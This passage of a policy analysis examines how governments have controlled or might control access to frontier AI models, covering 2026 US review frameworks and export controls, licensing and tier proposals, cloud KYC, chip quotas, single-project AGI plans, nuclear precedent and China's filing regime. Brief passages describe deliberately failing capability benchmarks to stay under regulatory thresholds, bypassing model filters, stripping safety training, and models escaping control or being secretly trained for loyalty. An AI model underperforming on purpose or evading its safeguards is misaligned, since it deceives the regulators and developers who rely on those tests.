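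The White House denied it. An official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that any engagement is voluntary. Quartz quotes the official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC's claim about Gold Eagle is weaker than its broader claim that officials influenced the partner lists. The Gold Eagle claim came from one unnamed person, and the White House announcement describes only work on software flaws. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the same is true of the section of the June order that the clearinghouse is based on. The broader claim is more believable because OpenAI had publicly limited a launch at officials' request three weeks earlier. The official may have been right that the government gives no formal approvals, but if companies accept every request, their customers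 wait just as long as they would if approval were required.

Sacks, who had opposed a licensing regime, disliked where things were going. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong new model that week, he wrote that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but did not reveal what was in it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

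Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the extent of the companies' commitment is also uncertain.

According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, keeps the model in a high-security environment, and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so a developer can't rely on persuading just one agency.

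There is a reasonable case for keeping the framework's benchmarks secret, but it doesn't explain why the government would also hide its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios in June that developers might game the benchmarks on which regulation depends. A developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks counted could train its model to fail a few of them and stay below the threshold. A bank that learned the criteria for trusted partners, by contrast, would not become less trustworthy.

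By September, companies wanted to be on the list but didn't know how to get on it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The hospital that applied to Anthropic could read the company's requirements before filling in the form, but it has not been shown the government's requirements.

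The US government has reportedly also tried to delay a foreign government's access to new models. In June, Anthropic said that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. In September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

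A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure US systems first and share the models with partners later. Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute. The company said only a set of US organisations could use the model while it worked with the government to expand access at home and abroad.

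### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

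Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are also to announce a process by that date to keep their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to review compliance by then.

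These promises concern how companies supervise their models. The published milestones do not mention who may buy a model or which outlets may sell it, so a company could meet or miss every deadline regardless of whom it sells to.

### Law, requests and unnamed sources

Of these measures, only the June export controls are known to have forced a developer to cut off customers.

| Measure | What the government did | Force on developers | Main evidence |
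|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Offered early review and joint choice of partners | Voluntary | Published text |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Required a licence and barred foreign nationals | Binding, with penalties | Anthropic's statements; Axios on the letter |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch | Request | OpenAI's statements; Associated Press for the number of customers |
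| Approval of partner lists, July | Reportedly took over the choice of partners | Disputed | Two unnamed people; White House denial |
| Framework, August | Set terms for the 30-day review | Voluntary | White House for its existence; unnamed sources for its contents |
| Delay of UK testing, September | Asked to test new models first | Request | Unnamed US official; British confirmation |
| Accord, 29 September | Agreed audits and board oversight | Voluntary | White House statements |

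### Is this "de facto licensing"?

Critics say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Insurance Journal (2026) made this argument three days after the export controls, pointing out that the June order had denied creating a licensing regime. The Next Web wrote in July that if Anthropic and OpenAI need approval for their partner lists, the government has "de facto distribution authority" without legislation or a regulatory agency.

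The government's control over access depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses a request. Anthropic is the clearest example. According to the official who spoke to Axios, it declined to pause its release, and the government responded with a binding order within days. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI surely took note of this before it "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not said so. Nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

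The other side can point to the text of the order and to how quickly the restrictions ended. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and OpenAI got its go-ahead in 12. The Congressional Research Service describes mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider, which suggests that no general requirement exists now. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) agrees that the administration's moves are not regulation in the sense of the EU's AI Act, but argues that they still shape access worldwide because the leading models are American.

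"De facto" is too weak for Fable and Mythos in June, because the Commerce Department required a licence. The phrase seems fair for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, but officials asked it to wait, and it had just watched them shut down its main rival's best models. The evidence is thinner after July. The official quoted by Politico described a standing policy of US review, but the government could test models first without having the power to reject them, and outsiders can't read the framework to check whether it has that power.

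Even where the phrase "licensed access point" fits, the arrangement lacks most of what people expect from a licence. A driver, for example, can read the rules, take the test and appeal an examiner's mistake. Anthropic complained about this lack of procedure in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process.

Officials have also controlled access by customer and by model, rather than by number of outlets. The roughly 20 organisations that got GPT-5.6 and the 100 or so that got Mythos were customers. The June controls applied to Fable itself, so they closed every outlet for it, and Anthropic could reopen all of those outlets once the government lifted the controls.

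## What licensed outlets and numerical caps have been proposed?

Researchers and legislators have proposed more formal systems in which a company would apply for permission under published rules instead of negotiating with officials case by case. The proposals differ most in what the permission would cover.

### Licences to build, release and supply

A state could require a licence to train a powerful model, to release it, or to run an outlet that sells access to it. The best-known early proposals are about training and release.

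*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers requiring a licence to release a new frontier model and requiring one to train it. With a licence to release, a developer could train a model freely but would need permission to offer it widely. Governments already license other risky activities in much this way. The paper also gives reasons to require permission before training starts. Thieves could steal the model before its release, and developers often use new models internally and show them to hired testers first. A developer might also keep a model to itself and sell only what the model helps it invent.

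If the developer of Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, had both licences, it could sell Heron through any number of outlets, because neither licence covers the outlets. A licence to supply would apply to each outlet separately, so a regulator could shut down one careless reseller and leave the rest open.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how licences for developers could grow out of existing reporting rules. Companies would first tell the government about their largest training runs. Later, a regulator might have to approve each of these runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments. The regulator might also decide whether a model could be released after independent testers had examined it. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from buying large numbers of advanced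 chips.

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, both told the US Senate that they favoured licensing, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers that managed their risks, tested models before deployment and reported incidents. Their proposal would have let regulators audit applicants. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US government has since become more worried about overregulation.

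The bills Congress discussed in 2026 mostly rely on audits. A bipartisan House draft would have private auditors examine models after training and would give no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The FRONTIER Act combines audits and incident reports with an emergency power, but *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Officials would have to foresee the model soon causing losses above $1 billion, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Unlike a licensing scheme, which makes developers wait for government approval, the bill would let a developer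 keep selling its model until a judge stopped it. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### Licensed hosts in allied countries

Belfield also offers the most direct proposal for licensed outlets. Under it, the United States and its allies would build a large computing centre together with private companies, probably on American soil, and train a frontier model there. People could then get access in one of two ways.

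The partnership could run the model itself and serve users in every member country. Or it could send the weights to licensed entities in each country, such as companies or public agencies. These entities could adapt the model for particular uses and sell access to it in their own countries.

Belfield thinks running the model centrally would be more secure, since fewer people could steal or misuse it. But member states may want their own copies, and running the model in several countries could make it faster and more efficient. An ally that had helped pay for the model might also dislike having to go through Washington for every query.

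Each licensee would have to let inspectors check that it hadn't copied the weights, passed them on, or retrained the model in ways that gave it dangerous abilities. Belfield suggests that a new International AI Agency could oversee this, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. He doesn't settle who would grant the licences, how many each country could have, or which users a licensee would have to refuse.

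His main comparison is with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it. The comparison supports letting many places use a dangerous material under supervision. But inspectors can detect diverted fuel by measuring what is left, whereas a host that copies a model still has the original, so inspectors would have to watch the computers and networks instead.

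Belfield supports his case with arguments and analogies, not a practical trial. He compares an allied project with purely private and purely national ones, and ranks it best for preventing misuse. He means misuse by whoever runs the project, such as a government that uses AI to weaken democracy, so the ranking is little help in judging the risk from a thief who reaches a model through its login page. He ranks the allied project below a national one for security against theft, and last for feasibility.

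The weights would also need strong protection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop most criminal gangs. He thought stopping hostile states would require the fourth or fifth. If the partnership sent the weights to ten countries, each country would need that protection.

In a later stage, the partnership might get the first or even the sole right to buy the most advanced chips. It would use the chips for training and then sell or transfer them to licensed entities, which would then depend on the partnership for hardware as well as for the model. Belfield accepts that this could reduce the number of leading AI projects from about four to one, and says it would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

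### Three hosts in the Netherlands

Belfield names the Netherlands as a possible member. Suppose it joins, the partnership trains Heron, and the Dutch government licenses three hosts: a commercial cloud company, a university computing centre and a public health agency.

The partnership tests Heron and sends each host a protected copy of the weights. The cloud company sells general access to Dutch businesses. The university adapts its copy for research, and the health agency adapts its own to examine hospital software. A hospital in Utrecht that wants to test its patient-records server can now apply to the health agency, which already knows the hospital.

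The hosts have different jobs, but they all have to keep the weights on machines that inspectors can examine. If the university wants to retrain Heron on a large collection of real attacks, the inspectors have to decide whether this would make the model too dangerous. They can't ban all retraining, because the university gets a copy partly so that it can adapt the model.

Suppose the inspectors find that an employee of the cloud company has copied the weights. The government can cancel the company's licence without cutting off the hospital, which uses another host. But the employee's copy will still work, and the company's customers will have to move to the other two hosts, which may not have enough chips to take them.

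The thief could try all three hosts. If the cloud company turns him down, the university might not hear about it unless the Dutch rules require hosts to tell each other about refusals. The hosts would also have to check where he was, because each licence covers service within the Netherlands. In June, Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Location is easier to check, but the thief can disguise his by sending his traffic through a Dutch computer.

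In this example, the Dutch government sets the limit of three hosts. It could add a fourth next year, which would give hospitals another option and mean that inspectors have to guard another copy of the model.

### Tiers set by regulators

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain propose rules that depend more on the model than on the host. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify which of three tiers a model belongs to, and the tier would determine who could use it and on what terms.

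The lowest tier is for learning. Its models have deliberately limited abilities, so anyone could download them or use them anonymously. The middle tier is for research and development, and users of its stronger models might have to register and prove their identity. The top tier is for frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes. The operator would log each use and be able to cut off access, and nobody could publish the weights.

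The regulator would score a model from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the possible consequences in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose Heron scores 3 for capability because it is very good at hacking. It scores 1 for autonomy because it only answers questions, 3 for consequences because its buyers use it on power grids, and 1 for declared use because its developer calls it a teaching aid. Heron goes into the top tier because a low score never cancels out a high one, so the developer can't lower its tier by describing it as educational.

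Toh and Jain also set an upper limit on how widely anyone may offer a model, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The limit must fall as the model becomes more capable, more autonomous or more dangerous in its field, and it may rise as the developer demonstrates safety. But they don't say how fast it should fall, and their curves are only illustrations. So two regulators could both follow the formula correctly and still disagree about whether ten organisations or ten thousand should have access to Heron.

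The evidence Toh and Jain cite is strongest on open weights. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. This is a good reason to doubt that a safety test on a published model will still apply after other people alter it, but it doesn't show how many attackers vetting users would stop. Toh and Jain also expect that weights will leak and that some developers abroad will publish theirs anyway, so they claim only that tiers would make this rarer and more expensive.

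### Checks at cloud hosts

Cloud companies are an attractive place for checks because training or running a large model takes many advanced chips, and few organisations own enough. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using these companies as go-betweens for regulators. Only customers who use enough computing power to develop or deploy frontier AI would face extra scrutiny, so small firms and individuals could rent computers as before.

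The proposal gives hosts duties that Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sums up as securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. This kind of KYC requirement differs from a licence because any company can open a cloud business as long as it carries out the checks.

These checks suit training better than everyday use. A developer training a frontier model may rent thousands of chips for months, which the host will notice. The thief with the login page and the security tester each send one short request, which uses far too little computing power to come near a threshold.

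Ansari therefore asks which controls would work while people are using a model. Hosts already know who their large training customers are, but requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs. Checking individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy than checking training runs.

Ansari examined 20 possible controls, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. The technology behind 15 of them was already in commercial use, including:

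- accounts that link requests to a customer
- rules about which customers can use a model
- limits on the region where a model runs
- limits on how many requests a customer can send
- procedures for suspending customers or withdrawing models

A regulator could build on these measures quickly, but they are weaker than they sound. Ansari says the account checks fall short of full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The category "per-deployment licensing" covers the companies' own access terms, not permission from a state. OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers, for example, depended on how much a customer had paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000, so a thief could reach a higher tier by spending more, without explaining what he wanted to do.

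Request limits are also a kind of numerical cap. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier 4,000. A state could order hosts to lower such limits. This would slow down someone scanning thousands of websites but do little to stop a person who needed one good answer.

Ansari assessed each control on paper against 12 kinds of adversary: developers, hosts, users and people who modify models, each at three levels of ability. Account identity was adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and not relevant to the other six. No control was adequate against a host with the resources of a state. This matters for licensing because a licensed host run by a hostile government could keep false records.

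These ratings are judgements about what the controls could do, not measurements of prevented attacks. A second person, who rated seven of the 20 controls for readiness, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. Ansari rated only commercial services, so the results don't cover models run on home computers.

### Limits on chips and computing

Several proposals set numerical limits on hardware or the amount of computing, rather than on the number of access channels. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes letting governments halt training runs above a certain size. The plan would combine know-your-customer (KYC) checks on chip buyers with a worldwide chip register and production quotas. A quota could make new frontier models harder to train, but it wouldn't limit how many companies sold the existing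 ones.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence built into the chip. A licence provider gives the operator a digital key that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip slows down or stops until the operator gets a new key. The main purpose is to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful, but a state could use the same method to control the outlets that run models.

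For instance, the Dutch regulator could give the cloud company enough computing for one month and refuse to renew it after a security failure, which would close the outlet without anyone entering the building. The company would still need to check its customers, because the chip can't distinguish the hospital's requests from the thief's.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government came closest to an official quota in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules for advanced AI chips and some model weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main figures, counted in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

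| Buyer or destination | Limit |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | None on chip sales |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 GPUs without a licence, not counted towards the national cap |
| Most other countries | The equivalent of 50,000 GPUs per country for companies without approved status |
| Countries that signed an agreement with the US | Up to 100,000 GPUs |
| "National" approved users | The equivalent of 320,000 GPUs over two years |
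| "Universal" approved users from close allies | Up to 7% of their global AI computing capacity in countries around the world |

Countries of concern such as China could not use these quotas. To become an approved user, a company had to meet requirements including those on cybersecurity, staff and supply chains. Approved users' chips did not count towards the national cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

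None of these limits capped the number of outlets. A country with a cap of 50,000 GPUs might have three hosts that own 30,000, 15,000 and 5,000. The cap would be full, but a fourth company could still order 1,700 GPUs and open a small service, and a fifth could become an approved user and get its own allocation. Or the first company could buy out the other two, leaving one outlet with the same 50,000 GPUs. People in the country could also use models running abroad, which would require no local chips.

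The controls on model weights were closer to licensing outlets. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a company would need a licence to export or transfer the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls this the first export control on AI model weights. A developer might therefore have needed permission to let a foreign host run its own copy of such a model, although there were exceptions for trusted users. The rule did not restrict publishing open weights or cap the number of hosts.

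Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS told officials not to enforce the framework and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. The quotas ended before anyone could tell whether they would have kept chips or models away from attackers.

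### Is anyone proposing a fixed number of outlets?

None of the proposals sets a fixed number of outlets, and no published plan for AI appears to do so. The numbers in these proposals apply to chips, computing or requests.

| Proposal | Who gives permission | What it covers | Main conditions | Numerical limit | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed entities in allied countries | Not settled | Running and adapting a joint model | Protect the weights; accept inspections | None on outlets | Argument and the uranium analogy |
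| Three access tiers | Independent body sets the tier | Use of models by risk | Vetting and logging for frontier models | None on outlets or users | Experiments that removed safety training |
| KYC at cloud hosts | No licence; the state requires checks | Large-scale computing; in later work, use of models | Identify customers; keep records | Possible limits on requests | Comparison with banking; survey of products |
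| Licences built into chips | A licence provider | Computing on each chip | Renew the key | Computing per key | Technical argument |
| AI Diffusion Framework | US Commerce Department | Exports of chips and closed weights | Security rules for approved users | Chips per country and company | National security argument |

A strict licence could still lead to a small number of outlets, even without a cap. If the Netherlands required hosts to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services, perhaps only one company would qualify. The government could then get more outlets by helping other companies improve their security. Under a cap of one, it would have to refuse a second company however secure that company was.

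Under Belfield's central service, the partnership's own model would have only one supplier, but other developers could keep selling theirs as long as they could get the chips. The Dutch government could go further and make its health agency the only distributor of every developer's models.

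## What would a government monopoly look like, and how close does China come?

The Dutch health agency could have a monopoly on distributing frontier models while private companies still built them. Suppose three companies each train a frontier model, and Dutch law makes them hand their models to the agency, which runs them and decides who may use them. The hospital in Utrecht would then have to apply to the agency for access, and the agency's checks would be the only ones the thief had to get past.

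Conversely, the state could train Heron itself, forbid anyone else to train a model as capable, and let forty companies sell access to it. That is a monopoly on building, and it does little about the thief, who can try all forty sellers.

People who propose government AI projects have mostly discussed who should build the models, and much less who could use them.

### One laboratory for the world

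In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international laboratory that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most human work.) Member states would ban all other training runs above a limit, and the paper suggests 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold the Biden administration later chose for its controls on model weights.

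Cloud companies would block runs above the computing limit. Members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join or that broke the rules. The limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing.

The laboratory would first try to design models that it could prove safe and that matched existing ones, and would stop if it failed. Its first products would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines. It would check that a result posed no danger and then share it with every member, since information costs almost nothing to copy. A hospital could give patients a drug that MAGIC's model had helped discover, even though nobody outside the laboratory had used the model. Anthropic's scanning product works on a similar principle.

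If the laboratory later built general-purpose systems that it considered safe, member states might deploy them and share the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify whether a hospital, for example, could then query the systems itself, or how many outlets each country would have. *Taking control* (2023), which presents the same plan, calls for "strict access policies", but these are security rules for the laboratory, alongside staff clearances and an isolated network.

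MAGIC would leave narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, on the market. The paper acknowledges that people could still misuse models below the limit, and it leaves aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

### A national project

A US government commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to protect such a project from spies. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.

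The best-known version of the idea comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it was the least bad option.

Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably work with the AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, rather than nationalise them outright. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would pay for much of the computing, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

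At first, the government would use the results for defence, for example to protect power grids and weapons from AI-assisted hacking. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies inside and outside the project would develop civilian uses and sell them privately. The state would keep control of military uses. Aschenbrenner also expected developers to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the best ones, so a hospital might have an older model to use while it waited for newer ones. He didn't say how anyone would decide that the dangerous period was over.

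He gives the example of Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. But a bomber and an airliner are different machines, whereas the same AI model can repair the hospital's login page or break into it. A company selling the civilian version would therefore depend on filters and customer checks, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted restrictions on uses that could be civilian or military.

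*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, pays more attention to access. It points out that competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project wouldn't have this incentive, so the rest of the world would probably get less access.

As a partial remedy, Forethought suggests that the project could do only the initial training and the safety tests. The government could require it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This is the version of Heron with forty sellers. But the government could later drop the sharing requirement, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its models to survive.

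Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but calls this view very uncertain. Its later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project shared between governments. Forethought described most of that work as research it didn't plan to continue.

### Would a single supplier be safer?

A company earns money from each customer it admits, so it loses a sale if it turns the thief down because his application looks doubtful, and a rival may take him anyway. A state agency with a fixed budget loses no income by refusing him.

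Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about building frontier AI. He fears that competition could push companies to race ahead and neglect safety. Forethought replies that competition can also make products safer, because companies examine each other's systems and some customers prefer safer products. It adds that regulation could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger.

A supplier with no commercial motive may have other bad incentives. The agency might reject far too many people because it would be blamed if it admitted a thief who shut down a power station, whereas nobody might ever find out if it turned away a hospital that would have found a serious flaw.

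Security is a second argument for a monopoly. One project has fewer systems to protect than five, and it could get more help from the intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models. Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more tempting target and might provoke attacks earlier. If the project were big enough, it could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. The government could also provide or require strong security at more than one company.

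Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a state can keep such secrets, since the US military hid the project's purpose from the public for years while employing about 130,000 people. But Soviet spies inside the project still passed details of the bomb to Moscow.

A monopoly on supply alone might make security worse. In the Dutch example, each of the three developers still has a copy of its own model, and the agency has a copy of all three. A thief now has four places to attack instead of three, and could steal every model from the agency. The agency could avoid this by checking customers and leaving the models on the developers' computers, but then the models would be no safer from theft than before.

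The last argument for a monopoly is that it would be clear who is responsible. If the agency refuses the thief, he has no other lawful outlet to try, so there are no others to warn about him. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will need a proper military chain of command and that no chief executive should have the final say over it.

But a single supplier can also fail everyone at once. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable, its customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If one agency had supplied every model and had to shut down, the hospital would have had no lawful frontier model at all. And if the thief did fool the agency, he might get all of the models with one approval. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single laboratory could be inefficient, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might do better but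 be somewhat less secure.

Fewer outsiders would also be able to find a monopoly's mistakes. Anthropic, for instance, tightened Fable's filters after researchers at Amazon found a way past them. Forethought expects fewer people to have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice in a single project. The government could hire independent testers, but it would decide what they could test.

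The state might also misuse the models itself. Forethought worries that the leaders of a single project could keep the best systems for themselves, or secretly train them to be loyal to one person, which would make a coup easier. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies are the greater danger, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that the US military could already seize power but is restrained by the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, and that Americans don't keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving companies their own.

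This answer depends on people being able to refuse. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need employees to cooperate, since AI would have replaced most of them. AI could replace soldiers and officials too. Forethought says it hasn't seen a convincing plan for making a very powerful project obey its checks and balances. The disagreement is partly about whether the old restraints on governments would still work once a government needed fewer people.

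### The atomic monopoly

The United States has run a monopoly like this before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of almost every facility that could produce fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The commission also owned all the material, whoever had made it. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract, and others could own research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb.

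The Act was much more specific than the AI proposals about who could use the material. People could apply to use it for research, medical treatment or another licensed purpose. The commission had to distribute enough for widespread independent research, but could never give any one applicant enough to build a weapon. It also had to take material back from anyone who broke its safety standards or used it for a purpose not stated in their application.

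For example, a hospital could have received material to treat patients and then lost it for running an undeclared experiment.

The limit on quantities of uranium or plutonium made sense because a bomb needs a certain amount. A similar limit is hard to apply to AI, since a thief may need only one good answer. Recalling copies of a model is also harder than recalling uranium, though a state that runs the model itself can close a user's account.

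*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the result as a "virtual Government monopoly" of the technology. The Act didn't allow private commercial use, and companies that hoped to generate electricity complained that they couldn't get the technical information they needed.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954. Walker and Wellock attribute this mostly to the Cold War, since the country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union, which the American monopoly didn't bind, would lead in civilian nuclear power, and that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviets. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, adds that after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, extreme secrecy no longer served much purpose.

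Congress gave up control of building first and kept control of the material for another ten years.

| Law | Who could own large production facilities | Who owned the nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 Act | The commission | The commission |
| 1954 Act | The commission and licensed companies | The US government |
| 1964 amendment | The same | Licensed companies could own it |

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a company could get a licence to build and run a reactor. But the government owned any plutonium the reactor made, paid the company a "fair price" for it, and decided which licensed users would get it. Those users couldn't pass the material on without permission or use it to build a weapon. This is close to the Dutch arrangement with three developers and one distributor. The US arrangement ended when a 1964 amendment removed the government's automatic title to material in licensed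 facilities, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The commission also shows that a public body can approve projects too readily. After 1954 it had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers, and Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency couldn't do all three. When a group of power companies applied in 1956 to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, the commission granted the permit despite reservations from its own panel of safety experts. It made no profit from the reactor, but it wanted the industry to succeed. A state AI supplier told to spread AI through the economy might have the same reason to accept a questionable customer.

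The commission had an easier start in one respect, because there was no commercial nuclear industry in 1946 and the government took over a technology that almost nobody else was using. A government that monopolised frontier AI today would have to take over services that people already use at work every day.

### China's filing system

China hasn't nationalised its AI industry. Companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent build their own models and compete with each other, but they must complete a government procedure before offering many of those models to the public.

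The system grew out of older internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, begins with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated text, voices and images, followed in January 2023. Under both, a company must file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

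China extended this approach to chatbots and similar services later in 2023 with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Providers whose services could influence opinion or mobilise people must go through their local cyberspace authority, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains.

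A company in Shanghai that wants to launch a public chatbot follows one of two procedures. If it has trained its own model, it completes a national filing. If the chatbot only sends users' questions to a model that another company has already filed, the company registers the chatbot with the local regulator instead. The Chinese word for the first procedure means "filing", but the process works much like a licence application because the provider can't launch until it is finished.

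The state has allowed a great many services to operate. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the regulator's totals up to the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert reports the additions for January–February and March–April.

| Period | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Total to the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
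| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total to the end of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The last row is a simple sum and doesn't subtract services that have since closed. Even so, China clearly isn't capping the number of channels. The regulator accepted 36 filings a month in March and April, about the same as the 2025 average of 37, so it doesn't seem to have been working towards a fixed number.

China shows no sign of a low limit on users either. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (January 2026) reported that the city's leading models had 1.439 billion registered users. That is roughly the population of China, which means many people must be using more than one service.

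The totals overstate the number of independent suppliers. One company can file several services, and each of the 530 registered applications relies on a filed model. The government could therefore disable many applications at once by withdrawing its approval of a popular model. The counts also leave out companies that applied and failed, or never applied because they expected to fail.

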